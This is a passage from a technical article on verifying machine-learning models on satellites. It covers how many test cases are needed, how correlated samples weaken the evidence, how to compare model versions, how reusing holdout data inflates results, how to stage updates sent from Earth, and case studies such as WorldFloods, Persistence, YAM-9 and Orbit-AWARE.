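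Controllers may have to meet much stricter limits. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the example of the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, which has a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 46,050 failure-free tests by the formula above. An attitude controller could be tested that many times only in simulation.

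### Allowing a few errors

The zero-failure test also fails many good filters. A filter that wrongly rejects 0.2% of clear pictures, a fifth of the limit, has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 pictures. A longer test that allows some errors would pass such a filter more often. In every test in this table, a filter with a 1% error rate has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Errors allowed | Pictures needed | Chance that a filter with a 0.2% error rate passes |
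|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |

A looser limit on the failure rate takes fewer test cases to verify. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates controllers trained by trial and error, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail.

When the AI gets some test cases wrong, the team should report a range for the true rate as well as the score. The common textbook range relies on a normal approximation that is unreliable for small tests. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives a range of 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows zero-width ranges like this, and others that extend above 100%, on a real test of 20 questions.

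The Wilson interval works better than the textbook interval, and the Clopper-Pearson interval is exact but often wider than necessary. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compares the methods for a model that finds 88% of 30 cases. The textbook interval is 76.3% to 99.6%, and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%. If the team required the whole interval to lie above 75%, the model would pass with the textbook interval but fail with the Wilson interval.

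### When 300 frames are not 300 cases

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, meaning that an error on one picture doesn't make an error on the next more likely. Neighbouring frames from one orbit break this assumption because they may show the same ice sheet in similar sunlight, so a filter that mistakes the first for cloud will probably mistake the second too. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe the general pattern, in which a system's inputs drift into a region where the software fails and stay there for a while. An error can also corrupt the software's internal state and cause more errors.

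Statisticians estimate the loss with a "design effect". If the pictures come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group, then *n* pictures carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose the team takes 30 pictures from each of ten passes and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 15.5, so the 300 pictures count as about 19 independent ones. A test with no errors would then rule out only error rates above roughly 14%.

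The conversion is approximate and depends on what the team wants to measure. In an experiment on documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent ones for estimating a median but 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. In tests of language models, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the margin of error, which is like losing almost nine-tenths of the questions.

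The problem is worse if a model labels every pixel. Young (2026) proves in *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* that an image *n* pixels wide, in which pixels resemble one another over a distance of *r* pixels, contains only about *n*²/*r*² independent samples. In one Arizona image, 148,716 test pixels were equivalent to 373 independent samples.

One remedy is to take one picture from each of many passes, spread over regions and seasons. Researchers disagree about whether test areas must also be far from the training areas. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) summarises both positions. Several studies found that nearby test areas inflate the score, while Wadoux and colleagues argue that forcing the areas apart can make the score too low if the test sites are a proper random sample. The Kathmandu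 study reports both scores and treats them as bounds on the true performance. A satellite team could do the same, and give more weight to the score from distant test areas if the satellite will photograph regions missing from the training data.

Even when the pictures are independent, the 299-picture result applies only to the kind of pictures the team sampled, so a clean run on summer scenes is little evidence of how the AI will perform in winter. Because of the self-blinding loop, the team also needs to sample at random before filtering, rather than from the pictures that reached Earth. If the reference set has quotas, the team should apply the rule to each kind of scene separately.

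Running the same pictures again adds no test cases. An unchanged filter on a healthy computer gives the same answers every month, so ten checks with the same 200 pictures provide no more evidence about accuracy than one check. The later checks can still reveal a hardware fault.

### Comparing two versions on the same pictures

To decide whether a candidate model is better than the one in service, the team should run both on the same pictures. Suppose that, on 500 independent pictures, the candidate corrects 20 of the current model's errors and makes 8 new ones. On the other 472, both models are right or both are wrong. The accuracy gain is (20 − 8) / 500, or 2.4 percentage points.

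Only the 28 pictures that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of these pictures would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The chance of 20 or more heads in 28 tosses is 1.8%. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the old version's favour gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.036. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test (1947). *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) reports that Thomas Dietterich preferred McNemar's test to comparing two separate percentages.

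Pairing, or testing both versions on the same pictures, makes the test more sensitive. If the old version had scored 90.0% on one set of 500 pictures and the candidate 92.4% on a different 500, the *p*-value would be about 0.18, because one set might have been easier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons for language models for the same reason.

A team that cares only whether the candidate is better can use the one-sided value, 0.018, but it has to choose between the one-sided and two-sided tests before seeing the results. *ARGORA* (2026) uses a one-sided test to check whether a system of debating language models corrects more errors than it introduces.

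#### Why eight regressions may still forbid the update

McNemar's test treats every picture as equally important. The 20 corrections might all be cloudy pictures that the old filter would have transmitted, wasting downlink, while the 8 regressions might be clear pictures that the new filter would delete. If 250 of the 500 pictures are clear, the new filter would then reject at least 3.2% of the clear pictures in the test, which exceeds the mission's limit of 1%.

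The regressions may also all be in one kind of scene. If the set contains 40 pictures of clear snow and the old filter got 38 right, eight regressions there would lower the score on those pictures from 95% to 75%, below the required 90%. For an attitude controller that must reach its target in every simulated run, one regression is enough reason to reject the update.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such cases negative flips and their share of the test cases the negative flip rate, here 1.6%. With only 500 pictures, the true rate could be almost 3%. Regressions are a normal result of retraining. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them across a standard set of language tasks, and *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high rate even when engineers fine-tune on the old and new data together. The team should therefore set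 a limit on regressions as well as a minimum gain, and list the critical pictures on which it will accept no regressions.

### How reuse weakens a reference set

Suppose a test passes 5% of bad candidates. The chance that it rejects all 20 of 20 independent bad candidates is 0.95^20, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

The simplest correction is to divide the allowance by the number of candidates. For 20 candidates, α drops from 5% to 0.25%, and the formula gives 597 pictures for the 1% limit, about twice as many as for one candidate. The combined chance of a false pass then cannot exceed 20 × 0.25%, or 5%. This holds even if the candidates tend to pass or fail together, as successive versions of one filter probably would.

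#### Candidates adapted to earlier results

Dividing by 20 is enough only if earlier test results do not influence later candidates. In practice, engineers look at what failed and retrain. If the filter missed six pictures of a salt lake, they may add similar pictures to the training data until it gets those six right, and it may still fail on other salt lakes. Automatic retraining that continues until a candidate passes has the same effect.

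*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a "reusable holdout" to limit this. Developers may study the training data freely, but they can query the held-out test data only through a program that restricts what they learn. One version compares a model's training score with its test score. If the two are close, the program returns only the training score, so they learn almost nothing new about the test set. If the scores differ by more than a set amount, it returns the test score with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) restricts the answer further, to yes or no.

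Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe software that tests each new version of a model and tells the developers only whether it passed. They calculate how much even this feedback increases the number of test cases needed. After *H* tests, there are 2^*H* possible sequences of passes and failures, and each could lead the developers to a different next version. The allowance has to cover all of them, which means dividing α by 2^*H* instead of *H*. For 20 candidates and the 1% limit, the zero-failure rule then requires 1,678 pictures.

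They also describe an arrangement that needs fewer test cases, in which the team retires the test set as soon as a candidate passes. Until then, every earlier candidate must have failed, so there is only one possible history, dividing by *H* is enough, and the requirement returns to 597. This would suit a satellite that seldom changes its filter, because the team would need a new set only after each successful update. The team can then use the old set for training.

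Both calculations assume that developers see only the verdict. A list of the failed pictures reveals far more. Engineers usually need such a list to find the cause of a failure, so they should get it from a separate diagnostic set. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021), a later account of the same software, advises using a final test set only once or hiding it completely from the developers.

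Measuring accuracy more precisely takes far more test cases. To test 32 candidate models and give a verdict after each, Renggli and colleagues require 6,279 labelled cases to measure accuracy to within 5 percentage points, and 156,955 to measure it to within 1 point, both with 99.99% confidence. They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable for a company, but few satellite teams could collect that many.

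One of their ways to reduce labelling suits a narrow radio link. The satellite can run both versions on unlabelled pictures and ask people to label only those on which the versions disagree. When the only possible answers are "cloudy" and "clear", each disagreement is either a correction or a regression. In the example with 500 pictures, 28 labels would have given the same *p*-value. At 49 kilobytes each, 28 thumbnails take about a day and a half of SpIRIT's downlink, compared with more than three weeks for all 500. But the 28 labels cannot show how accurate either version is, because both may be wrong on the same unlabelled pictures.

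### Tests that can stop early

Checking results as they arrive and stopping when they look good makes an inadequate filter more likely to pass. Suppose a team plans a zero-failure test on 299 pictures, sees one error, and continues to 473 because the table allows one error there. A filter with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing each test alone, but a 7.6% chance of passing at least one of them. A third attempt, with two errors allowed in 628, raises this to 9.3%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes the same problem in robotics and presents a method that allows for repeated checks.

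A sequential test builds the stopping rule into the calculation. Abraham Wald developed a simple version in the 1940s. A team using it to test a cloud filter could regard an error rate of 2% as good and 10% as unacceptable, and keep a running number that starts at 1. A correct answer is 0.98/0.90 times as likely from a good filter as from a bad one, so it multiplies the number by 1.089. Each error multiplies the number by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. The filter passes if the number reaches 20 and fails if it falls to 1/20.

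If the true error rate is 10% or more, the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test continues. Likewise, a filter with an error rate of 2% or less has at most a 5% chance of failing. Without errors, the filter passes after 36 pictures, which take 54 seconds. One error adds 20 pictures. A very bad filter fails quickly, since three errors in the first 24 pictures are enough. A fixed zero-failure test for the 10% limit needs only 29 pictures, seven fewer, because it does not continue after an error.

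This freedom is useful on a satellite that may overheat or lose power partway through a check. The software can save the running number and resume later, and the error limits still hold. *AnyRank* (2026) recommends such methods for robots because hardware tests are often too small for the usual approximations.

The pictures have to come in random order, because if all the snow scenes were at the end, the test might stop before reaching them. Each kind of scene also needs its minimum number of pictures, even when a sequential test is used for the overall error rate.

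*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that sequential testing reduced the number of trials needed to compare robot controllers by 25% to 35%. Scores that gave partial credit could reduce it further than pass-or-fail results. For an attitude controller, the team could record how far each run ends from its target, because an increase in that error from 0.1 to 0.4 degrees would be visible long before any run failed.

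### When only a few dozen cases fit

Some spacecraft can run very few test cases. Joukhadar and colleagues recovered results for only 20 pictures after SpIRIT's update. The table shows what tests of different sizes can establish if the cases are independent.

| Cases | Highest error rate consistent with no errors, at 95% confidence | Chance of exposing a 20% error rate | Chance of exposing a 1% error rate |
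|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 98.8% | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99.9% | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% | over 99.9% | 45% |
| 299 | 1.0% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A small test is therefore much better at detecting a badly broken model than a slightly worse one. Suppose ground tests leave a 10% chance that an update has gone wrong and a 90% chance that it has the intended 1% error rate. If "gone wrong" means a 20% error rate, 30 correct answers out of 30 reduce the chance that the update has gone wrong from 10% to about 0.02%. If it means a 2% error rate, they reduce that chance only to 7.6%. After such a result, the team can report that it found no gross failure, but it cannot claim to have verified the 1% limit.

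The starting figure of 10% is hard to justify. Salako and Zhao deal with this by asking assessors to state only the prior beliefs they can defend, then calculating with the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

One error in 30 is also hard to interpret. A filter with an acceptable 1% error rate would make at least one error in 30 pictures about a quarter of the time, but the result is consistent with a true error rate of almost 15%. The picture the filter got wrong may be more informative than the count. If it shows clear snow, the team can test the filter on more pictures of snow.

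Choosing test cases that are likely to expose faults can partly make up for having few of them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the value of a test that exposes a bad system 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. One clean result divides the odds that the system is bad by nine. If the bad system failed once in 1,000 ordinary tests and the good one once in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence. For a cloud filter, the best test cases of this kind are scenes on which earlier versions failed. Good results on these scenes do not measure the filter's error rate in everyday use.

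A small test should also have a third result, "undecided", which leaves the model in service. Geng and colleagues' acceptance rule, for example, postpones any decision until 48 cases are available. While the weights stay the same, the team can combine checks that use different pictures, so ten clean checks of 30 pictures each would satisfy the 299-picture rule. When the weights change, the count for the new version starts at zero.

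## Testing an update sent from Earth

A retrained filter has no record in orbit, even if the old one performed well. Before letting the new filter delete pictures, the team needs evidence that the satellite received the tested file and runs it correctly, and that the new filter works better than the old one on real pictures.

### The steps and their pass conditions

The table gives a procedure for the imaginary mission's cloud filter, with illustrative figures. If a candidate fails any step, the current model stays in service.

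| Step | Action | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test on Earth | Engineers convert the candidate to the flight chip's number format and run it on a ground copy of the flight computer | At least 90% right in every kind of scene, at most 1% of clear pictures rejected, no regressions on critical pictures |
| 2. Sign | The approver signs a package with the weights, threshold, scale factors and known answers | The signed files are identical to the tested ones |
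| 3. Transmit | The ground station sends numbered pieces | The satellite confirms every piece |
| 4. Verify the file | The satellite stores the package, reads it back and checks the signature | The signature is valid, and the package names this satellite, this model and a newer version |
| 5. Load it inactive | The candidate goes into separate memory, with no power to delete | It fits, and the model in service still passes its own known-answer test |
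| 6. Match known answers | The flight computer runs ten stored pictures through the candidate | Every cloud probability is within 0.001 of the ground copy's |
| 7. Compare with the model in service | Both models classify the same labelled pictures | The candidate meets the limits in step 1 and the agreed minimum gain |
| 8. Run in shadow mode | Both models classify live pictures, but only the old one acts | No crashes or overheating, and labels show that the candidate stays within the 1% limit |
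| 9. Grant authority in stages | The candidate controls a growing share of deletions | It stays within the 1% limit at each stage |
| 10. Keep the old version | The satellite stores the old model with its own settings | The old model still loads and passes its known-answer test |

The digital signature in step 2 is a number that the team calculates from the package with a secret key. The satellite checks it with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the package or signed it with a different key. A checksum gives no such protection, because anyone can calculate a valid one for a harmful file. But a signature shows only who approved the file, so Hitomi's faulty thruster table would have passed this check if its operators had signed it.

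The team can do much of step 7 on Earth if it has copies of the reference pictures. Once the outputs match the known answers, running those pictures again in orbit adds little. The satellite should instead test the update on recent pictures that never reached the ground. It needs labels for these pictures, which the team can make from thumbnails.

Shadow mode takes a lot of computation because every picture passes through two models. It also produces few labels, so the satellite should save the pictures on which the models disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree, in case both are wrong.

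A safe first stage is to delete a picture only when both the old filter and the candidate reject it. The old filter would have deleted that picture anyway, so the candidate cannot cause additional loss. The candidate could then decide alone for a random tenth of the pictures, and eventually for all of them, while the separate program still keeps its 1% sample of rejected pictures.

Shadow mode gives weaker evidence for an attitude controller because the candidate's commands never reach the wheels, so the sensors show only the results of the old controller's commands. A candidate that overshoots a little more each time could look harmless for months. An updated controller needs testing in closed-loop simulation first, then in small turns of the actual spacecraft with conventional software ready to take over.

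Orbit-AWARE, the design by Geng and colleagues for managing satellite AI, includes signing updates, loading them inactive, running them in shadow mode and activating them in stages, but their simulation did not test these steps. Flights have tested other parts of the procedure.

### WorldFloods, the first full cycle

*In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery* (Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues, 2023) describes the first case in which engineers retrained a model on pictures from an orbiting camera and ran the new weights on the same satellite. The WorldFloods software labels each pixel as land, water or cloud and sends down an outline of the water. It flew on a D-Orbit carrier vehicle launched on 30 June 2021.

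The team had trained the original models on Sentinel-2 images, which are calibrated and show details as small as 10 metres. The carrier's camera resembled a webcam, was uncalibrated, and had a resolution of about 1 kilometre. The original model produced mostly random noise on the carrier's pictures. Matching the colours of the two cameras did not help, and neither did retraining on Sentinel-2 images reduced to a similar resolution.

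The operators downloaded four pictures, and the team outlined the water, land and cloud by hand. They cut the pictures into 5,048 overlapping tiles for training. They trained each type of model on three pictures and tested it on the fourth, then repeated this until each picture had been used for testing. No picture therefore had tiles in both the training and test sets. The retrained models did about as well on the new camera as the originals had on Sentinel-2, or better, but the evidence comes from only four scenes.

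The mission limited uploaded packets to 500 kilobytes, which influenced the choice of model. The two largest networks took up 8.3 and 15 megabytes in the flight chip's format. The team chose a 540-kilobyte network, which offered the best compromise between accuracy and size, and uploaded its weights in compressed form. The rest of the software stayed the same. A setting in the run command selects the folder of weights, so operators can store a new model without overwriting the old one.

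Before the flight, the team tested the software on desktop computers with the same type of AI chip, then on a "flatsat", a ground copy of the satellite's computer. They also ran a simple model on a stored Sentinel-2 image, both on the flatsat and in orbit, which amounts to a known-answer test. The two water maps agreed on more than 99.99% of the image. The job took 1,091 seconds on the ground and 913 in orbit, so a time limit based on the flatsat would have been slightly too long.

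An image of that size has about 120 million pixels, so 99.99% agreement still allows about 12,000 to differ. These would hardly matter if they were scattered along shorelines, but a cluster of them could erase a small lake from the map. A pass condition for maps should therefore also limit the size of the largest patch of differing pixels.

That comparison used a different model from the one the team later uploaded. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues show one map that the retrained model made in orbit, from a picture it had not trained on. They judge the map accurate overall, with some false water in a corner where the camera darkens the image. The flight showed that a model can be retrained, sent to the spacecraft and loaded. Deciding whether to replace the model was easy in this case, because the old one was useless on this camera and neither version could delete anything.

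### Persistence, a year-long comparison

The Canadian company Mission Control designed its Persistence mission to test whether a model works better with repeated updates than when left unchanged. *Advancing AI Reliability for Space Missions through Machine Learning Operations* (Bonham-Carter, Pascual and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan. A small satellite built by Spire Global would classify its own pictures for at least a year. The ground team would retrain some models on new pictures, leave others unchanged, and compare them. Both sets of models would use the same camera, so a change in season or an ageing sensor would affect both.

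The paper describes the frozen models in one place as unchanged since before launch, and in another as frozen after commissioning, the first period of checks in orbit. The choice could decide the result, because a model that has never trained on the real camera's pictures may be very easy to beat, as WorldFloods showed.

Each new model has to pass several tests on Earth:

- Its training pictures must resemble the satellite's in resolution, altitude and processing, and include all the classes it has to recognise.
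- It must classify at least 70% of the labelled test pictures correctly.
- The team runs it on a small set of pictures from another satellite with the same type of camera.
- The team trains it on successive blocks of data and tests it each time on the next block. Its accuracy must level off above 70%.
- It must run on hardware like the satellite's.

Testing on the next block imitates an update's task well, since a model trained on past pictures is always used on later ones. In the team's rehearsal, each block held pictures from one season. Accuracy on the next block fell at first and then rose, partly because, according to the team, the blocks did not form a true time sequence.

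The 70% mark is too low to stop a much worse model from replacing a good one. The model prepared for launch scored 86.9% on Sentinel-2 pictures, but a candidate scoring 71% could pass all the published tests because none of them compares it directly with the model in service. The hardware test is also weaker than a known-answer test, since it requires the model to run but sets no limit on how far its outputs may differ from the expected ones.

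The satellite launched in June 2025. *Mission Control offers in-orbit testbed for AI models* (Werner, 2025) reported that August that the satellite was still in commissioning. In December, *New Collaboration with NASA’s Jet Propulsion Laboratory* (Mission Control, 2025) announced that the mission's data would support a NASA demonstration. Mission Control does not appear to have published any results comparing the updated and frozen models, so Persistence so far shows how a team planned its updates, but not whether they helped.

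### Updates that arrive in parts

Persistence saves uplink capacity by sending patch files, which contain only the parts of a model that changed. The satellite combines each patch with the file it already has. A patch works only with the right starting file, so the satellite has to check that file before applying the patch and check the finished model afterwards.

*Resource-Aware Parameter-Efficient Model Adaptation for Onboard High-Dimensional Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make the update smaller. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. The method represents the change to all of them as the product of two narrow tables of numbers. If each table measures 1,000 by 4, the team sends 8,000 numbers, and the satellite multiplies the tables and adds the result to the old weights. The researchers tested the method on the ground with four collections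 of images. Because an upload of 8,000 numbers can alter all million weights, the small file size does not justify a shorter test.

A different approach is to send the whole model but start with its most important weights. Kondrateva, Dietzel and Scheuermann, in *Quantority*, treat the weights furthest from zero as the most important, because they usually affect the answer most. For a network of 15 million weights, the transmission has three stages:

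1. The ground station sends a map of which weights are in the priority group, about 30% of the total, with a rough value for each. The satellite sets all the others to zero.
2. It sends the exact values of the priority weights, which replace the rough ones.
3. It sends all the remaining weights.

In a simulation with one ground station, the full transfer took about 53 hours. When the first transmission period ended, less than an hour after the start, the incomplete network classified 86% of ordinary test photographs correctly. With a tenth of the exact weights, it classified 93% correctly.

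The benefit of running an incomplete model depends heavily on the link. At the simulated speed of 500 kilobits a second, 15 million 32-bit weights would take only 16 minutes to send continuously. Gaps between contacts roughly doubled the total time, and much of the remaining delay probably came from waiting for the satellite to acknowledge 200-byte packets. Zhang and colleagues measured an average uplink of 12 megabits a second on a working satellite. At that speed, a 528-megabyte model would take about six minutes to send, so the satellite would have little reason to run an incomplete one.

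#### Why every mixture needs its own test

A network that has received only part of an update can give wrong answers even if the old and new versions are both correct. Suppose a tiny network has two layers. The old version multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and the new version multiplies it by −2 and then by −3, so both give 6 times the input. If only the first new layer has arrived, the satellite multiplies by −2 and then by 3. This gives −6 times the input, which reverses the sign of every answer.

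Real networks have millions of weights, but they have the same problem because training adjusts their layers to work together. If an update arrives in ten pieces in a fixed order and the satellite applies each one on arrival, it will run nine mixtures of old and new weights before the new model is complete. If the pieces can arrive in any order, there are 1,022 possible mixtures.

Kondrateva and colleagues avoid mixing old and new weights by setting those that have not arrived to zero, but each incomplete network is still a separate version. They also found that accuracy does not always rise as more weights arrive. *Parameter Prioritization for Efficient Transmission of Neural Networks in Small Satellite Applications* (Kondrateva, Dietzel and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier scheme that divides the weights into priority groups and has the satellite use the incomplete model immediately.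 When the later study tested that scheme with four groups, the network with a fifth of its weights was right 10% of the time, no better than guessing among ten classes.

*Quantority* adds a flag to each transmission to control whether the satellite uses the new weights at once or stores them for later. Engineers know the order of transmission, so they can build each incomplete version on Earth and choose good times to switch. For a filter that deletes pictures, they should flag a version for use only if it has passed the full ground test, and the satellite should switch to it only if every earlier piece has arrived. Each version also needs its own known answers, and the team must count it as another candidate when calculating how many test cases are needed.

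The old model should stay in use until one of these versions performs better. A new filter that is available today and right 86% of the time is worth using if the current filter's output is noise, as on WorldFloods, but not if the current filter is right 95% of the time.

### New prompts on YAM-9

YAM-9, a satellite operated by Loft Orbital, carries Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google DeepMind. On 16 April 2026, the model classified and described new pictures entirely on board, according to *NAVI-Orbital* (2026), which presents the software. Operators give the model a new task by sending a prompt in plain English, without changing its weights.

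*In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) quotes the developers as saying that teaching a satellite to recognise something new used to involve writing command sequences, revalidating the onboard software and sending up new programs. They say people without specialist training can now do it by editing a prompt. This process no longer includes revalidation, although a new prompt can change the answers as much as new weights can.

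Welsh and colleagues measured how a prompt's wording affects accuracy in a different model, one with frozen weights that they tested on the ground. The model outlined the parts of spacecraft in pictures. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses parts or raises false alarms. Describing the spacecraft's body as "boxy or cylindrical", among other details, raised the score for that part from 0.267 to 0.485. Saying that solar panels extend from the spacecraft raised the panels' score from 0.367 to 0.580. Prompts that were too wordy made the model miss more parts. An operator who tidies up a prompt could undo such a gain without noticing. Welsh and colleagues recommend structured validation of prompts before flight.

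In ground tests, the YAM-9 software sorted 88.16% of 7,960 images correctly into categories such as beaches and residential areas. That figure applies to the test's prompt and images, and is weak evidence of how well the model would find railway hubs in YAM-9's own pictures, which the software processed without correction or fine-tuning for the camera. By July 2026, the software had analysed only two live captures in orbit.

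A prompt should therefore go through the same admission procedure as a new set of weights, though it is much easier to test. It is only a few hundred bytes, so it transmits quickly, and engineers can run the old and new wording through an identical model on Earth. The package should name the exact model the prompt was written for, because a prompt tuned for one version may work badly with the next. The procedure can be shorter when little depends on the answer. A mistake may do little harm if an operator asks one question and reads the reply, but a prompt that determines which pictures the satellite keeps affects the mission as much as the cloud filter does and should go through the full procedure.

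### Orbit-AWARE and the loss of evidence

A team that compares two models on pictures from orbit usually has to use the pictures the old model selected. Geng and colleagues designed Orbit-AWARE, published in November 2026, to address this problem. A failing filter can create a self-blinding loop by ranking important pictures too low. It can also rank unimportant pictures so high that they fill the downlink and displace the ones people on Earth need to respond to a disaster and repair the filter.

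In this design, software constantly monitors the incoming pictures, the filter's scores and the transmission queue, and the satellite always keeps some pictures that the filter did not select. If the monitor finds signs of trouble, the satellite keeps more of these unselected pictures without waiting for anyone to confirm a fault. An AI agent then looks for the cause and proposes which pictures to send. The agent cannot delete data or activate a model by itself, because fixed rules control both actions. People on Earth label the pictures, train a candidate model, sign it and send it to the satellite.

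#### A replay with an artificial order

Geng and colleagues tested parts of this design on stored images from a Southern California fire. The filter, trained on other disasters, had to find critical images, those with at least one building destroyed or badly damaged. Of the 577 images, 130 were critical, and the simulated satellite could send only 58 images.

Sorting the images created the drift. Across 18 successive groups, the critical images appeared in order of falling score and the others in order of rising score. In the first group, the filter gave critical images an average score of 0.9995 and the others 0.1175. In the last, the averages were 0.4042 and 0.9998. Neither the images nor the filter had changed, so the order alone made the filter appear to go from nearly perfect to badly wrong.

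| Method | Critical images among the 58 sent |
|---|---|
| Always follow the filter | 32 |
| Reserve a fixed share for images chosen without the filter | 28 |
| Respond by a fixed rule after a delay | 35 |
| Orbit-AWARE | 40 |
| Know every correct label | 54 |

Orbit-AWARE started its protective measures in the third group, while the fixed rule did not respond until the seventeenth. The filter did not stay reliable in any run of the replay, so the replay cannot show how often such an early alarm would be false.

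Geng and colleagues also calculate a combined score, weighted 60% on critical images delivered and 40% on improvement of the model. Orbit-AWARE scored 48.38 and the fixed rule 44.69. Orbit-AWARE's whole advantage came from delivering five more critical images. The fixed rule did slightly better on improving the model, with 8.48 points to 7.00.

#### The gate's decisions

Before replacing the filter, Orbit-AWARE compares the candidate with the original by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen critical image a higher score than a randomly chosen other image. Suppose two critical images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two others score 0.6 and 0.1. The critical image scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

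The gate waits until Earth has received at least 48 images. It then accepts a candidate whose AUROC on those images is no more than 0.05 below the original's. The replay also calculated an audit AUROC, which the gate did not use.

| Images received | Critical | Other | Candidate's AUROC minus the original's | Decision | Audit AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 24, 36 | 11, 19, 27 | 1, 5, 9 | Not used | Postpone | Original 0.631 |
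| 48 | 33 | 15 | −0.107 | Reject | Candidate 0.651, original 0.631 |
| 58 | 40 | 18 | −0.033 | Accept | Candidate 0.696, original 0.631 |

On the images received, both candidates looked worse than the model in service. The gate rejected the first, although the audit showed it was slightly better. It accepted the second, which the audit showed was clearly better, only because the rule tolerates a small loss. Compared with the audit, the gate underrated the first candidate by 0.127 and the second by 0.098, and both errors were about twice the tolerance or more.

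#### What selective downlink does to the comparison

Suppose there are 100 critical pictures. The old filter ranks 60 of them high enough to send, and the other 40 never reach Earth. A candidate filter recognises 55 of the 60 and 30 of the 40, for a total of 85, compared with the old filter's 60. But on the pictures that reached Earth, the old filter scores 60 out of 60 and the candidate scores 55. A gate that uses only those pictures would count the candidate's five regressions but none of its 30 corrections, and so would rate it worse than the old filter.

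The bias can also favour the candidate. If the old filter fills the downlink with false alarms, a candidate that ranks them lower gets credit for each one, while data that the candidate would wrongly flag may never reach Earth.

In the replay, critical images made up 69% of those sent but only 23% of the total. That difference alone does not distort AUROC, which always compares a critical image with a non-critical one, but AUROC does depend on which images of each kind arrive. The artificial order may have made this selection problem worse, because the early groups contained the images that the original filter ranked best, and those images stayed in the evidence for every later decision.

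#### What small samples do to it

With only 15 non-critical images, a candidate that ranks one of them at the top instead of the bottom loses a fifteenth of the AUROC scale, or 0.067, which is more than the gate's tolerance. With 18 images, the loss is 0.056. One unusual image or wrong label could therefore reverse either decision.

With 33 critical and 15 other images, an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.08, by a standard approximation. Testing both models on the same images reduces the standard error of the difference between their AUROCs, but it is still above 0.05 unless the models rank the images very similarly. The first rejection could therefore be due to chance, selective downlink or both. The two decisions are not enough to determine the cause, because the second reused the images from the first.

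The gate should require a minimum number of each kind of image, because with only an overall minimum of 48, all but one could be critical. Requiring more than 20 of each would at least prevent one image from using up the whole tolerance. The gate should also keep comparing candidates with a fixed early version, as Orbit-AWARE did in the replay, so that small permitted losses cannot add up.

Random sampling can correct the selection bias. If the satellite also sends a random quarter of the pictures that the old filter ranks low, about ten of the 40 missing critical pictures will arrive, and the team can count each one four times. On average, this gives the right total of 85. But a satellite that can send only a tenth of its pictures cannot send a sample that large. If it sends a twentieth of the low-ranked pictures, about two of the 40 will arrive, each counting 20 times, and the estimate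 will depend on those two. Random pictures also take the place of useful ones. In the replay, the method that reserved a fixed share for random pictures delivered four fewer critical images than following the filter alone.

Shadow mode is a less demanding remedy. The satellite can run the inactive candidate alongside the old model on everything the camera records, and send thumbnails of the pictures they rank differently, including those the old filter would have discarded. In the example with 100 critical pictures, it would send thumbnails of the 30 corrections and the five regressions. Operators could then use a gate based on evidence already on Earth only to decide whether a candidate is good enough to enter shadow mode, where wrongly accepting one would waste computing time but lose no pictures. Geng and colleagues include shadow operation in their design, but the replay did not test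 it. The replay also accepted its candidate only after using the whole transmission budget, so it gives no evidence of how the new model would have performed in service.

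## Testing a model that is trained on board

A test result applies only to the weights that were tested, and every training step changes them. In August 2025, Edge Node Lite trained its Moon-finding model in orbit for about 13 minutes. The settings that Lupu and colleagues give imply roughly 900 training steps, or more than one a second. The imaginary mission's self-check takes about eight minutes. If the mission's cloud filter kept training at that pace during the check, the result would be more than 500 steps out of date by the end.

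One solution is to train a separate copy of the model, stop training, and test the copy before it replaces the model in service. The other is to let the model in service keep learning, but only within limits that keep the last test result valid.

### Training a copy and promoting it

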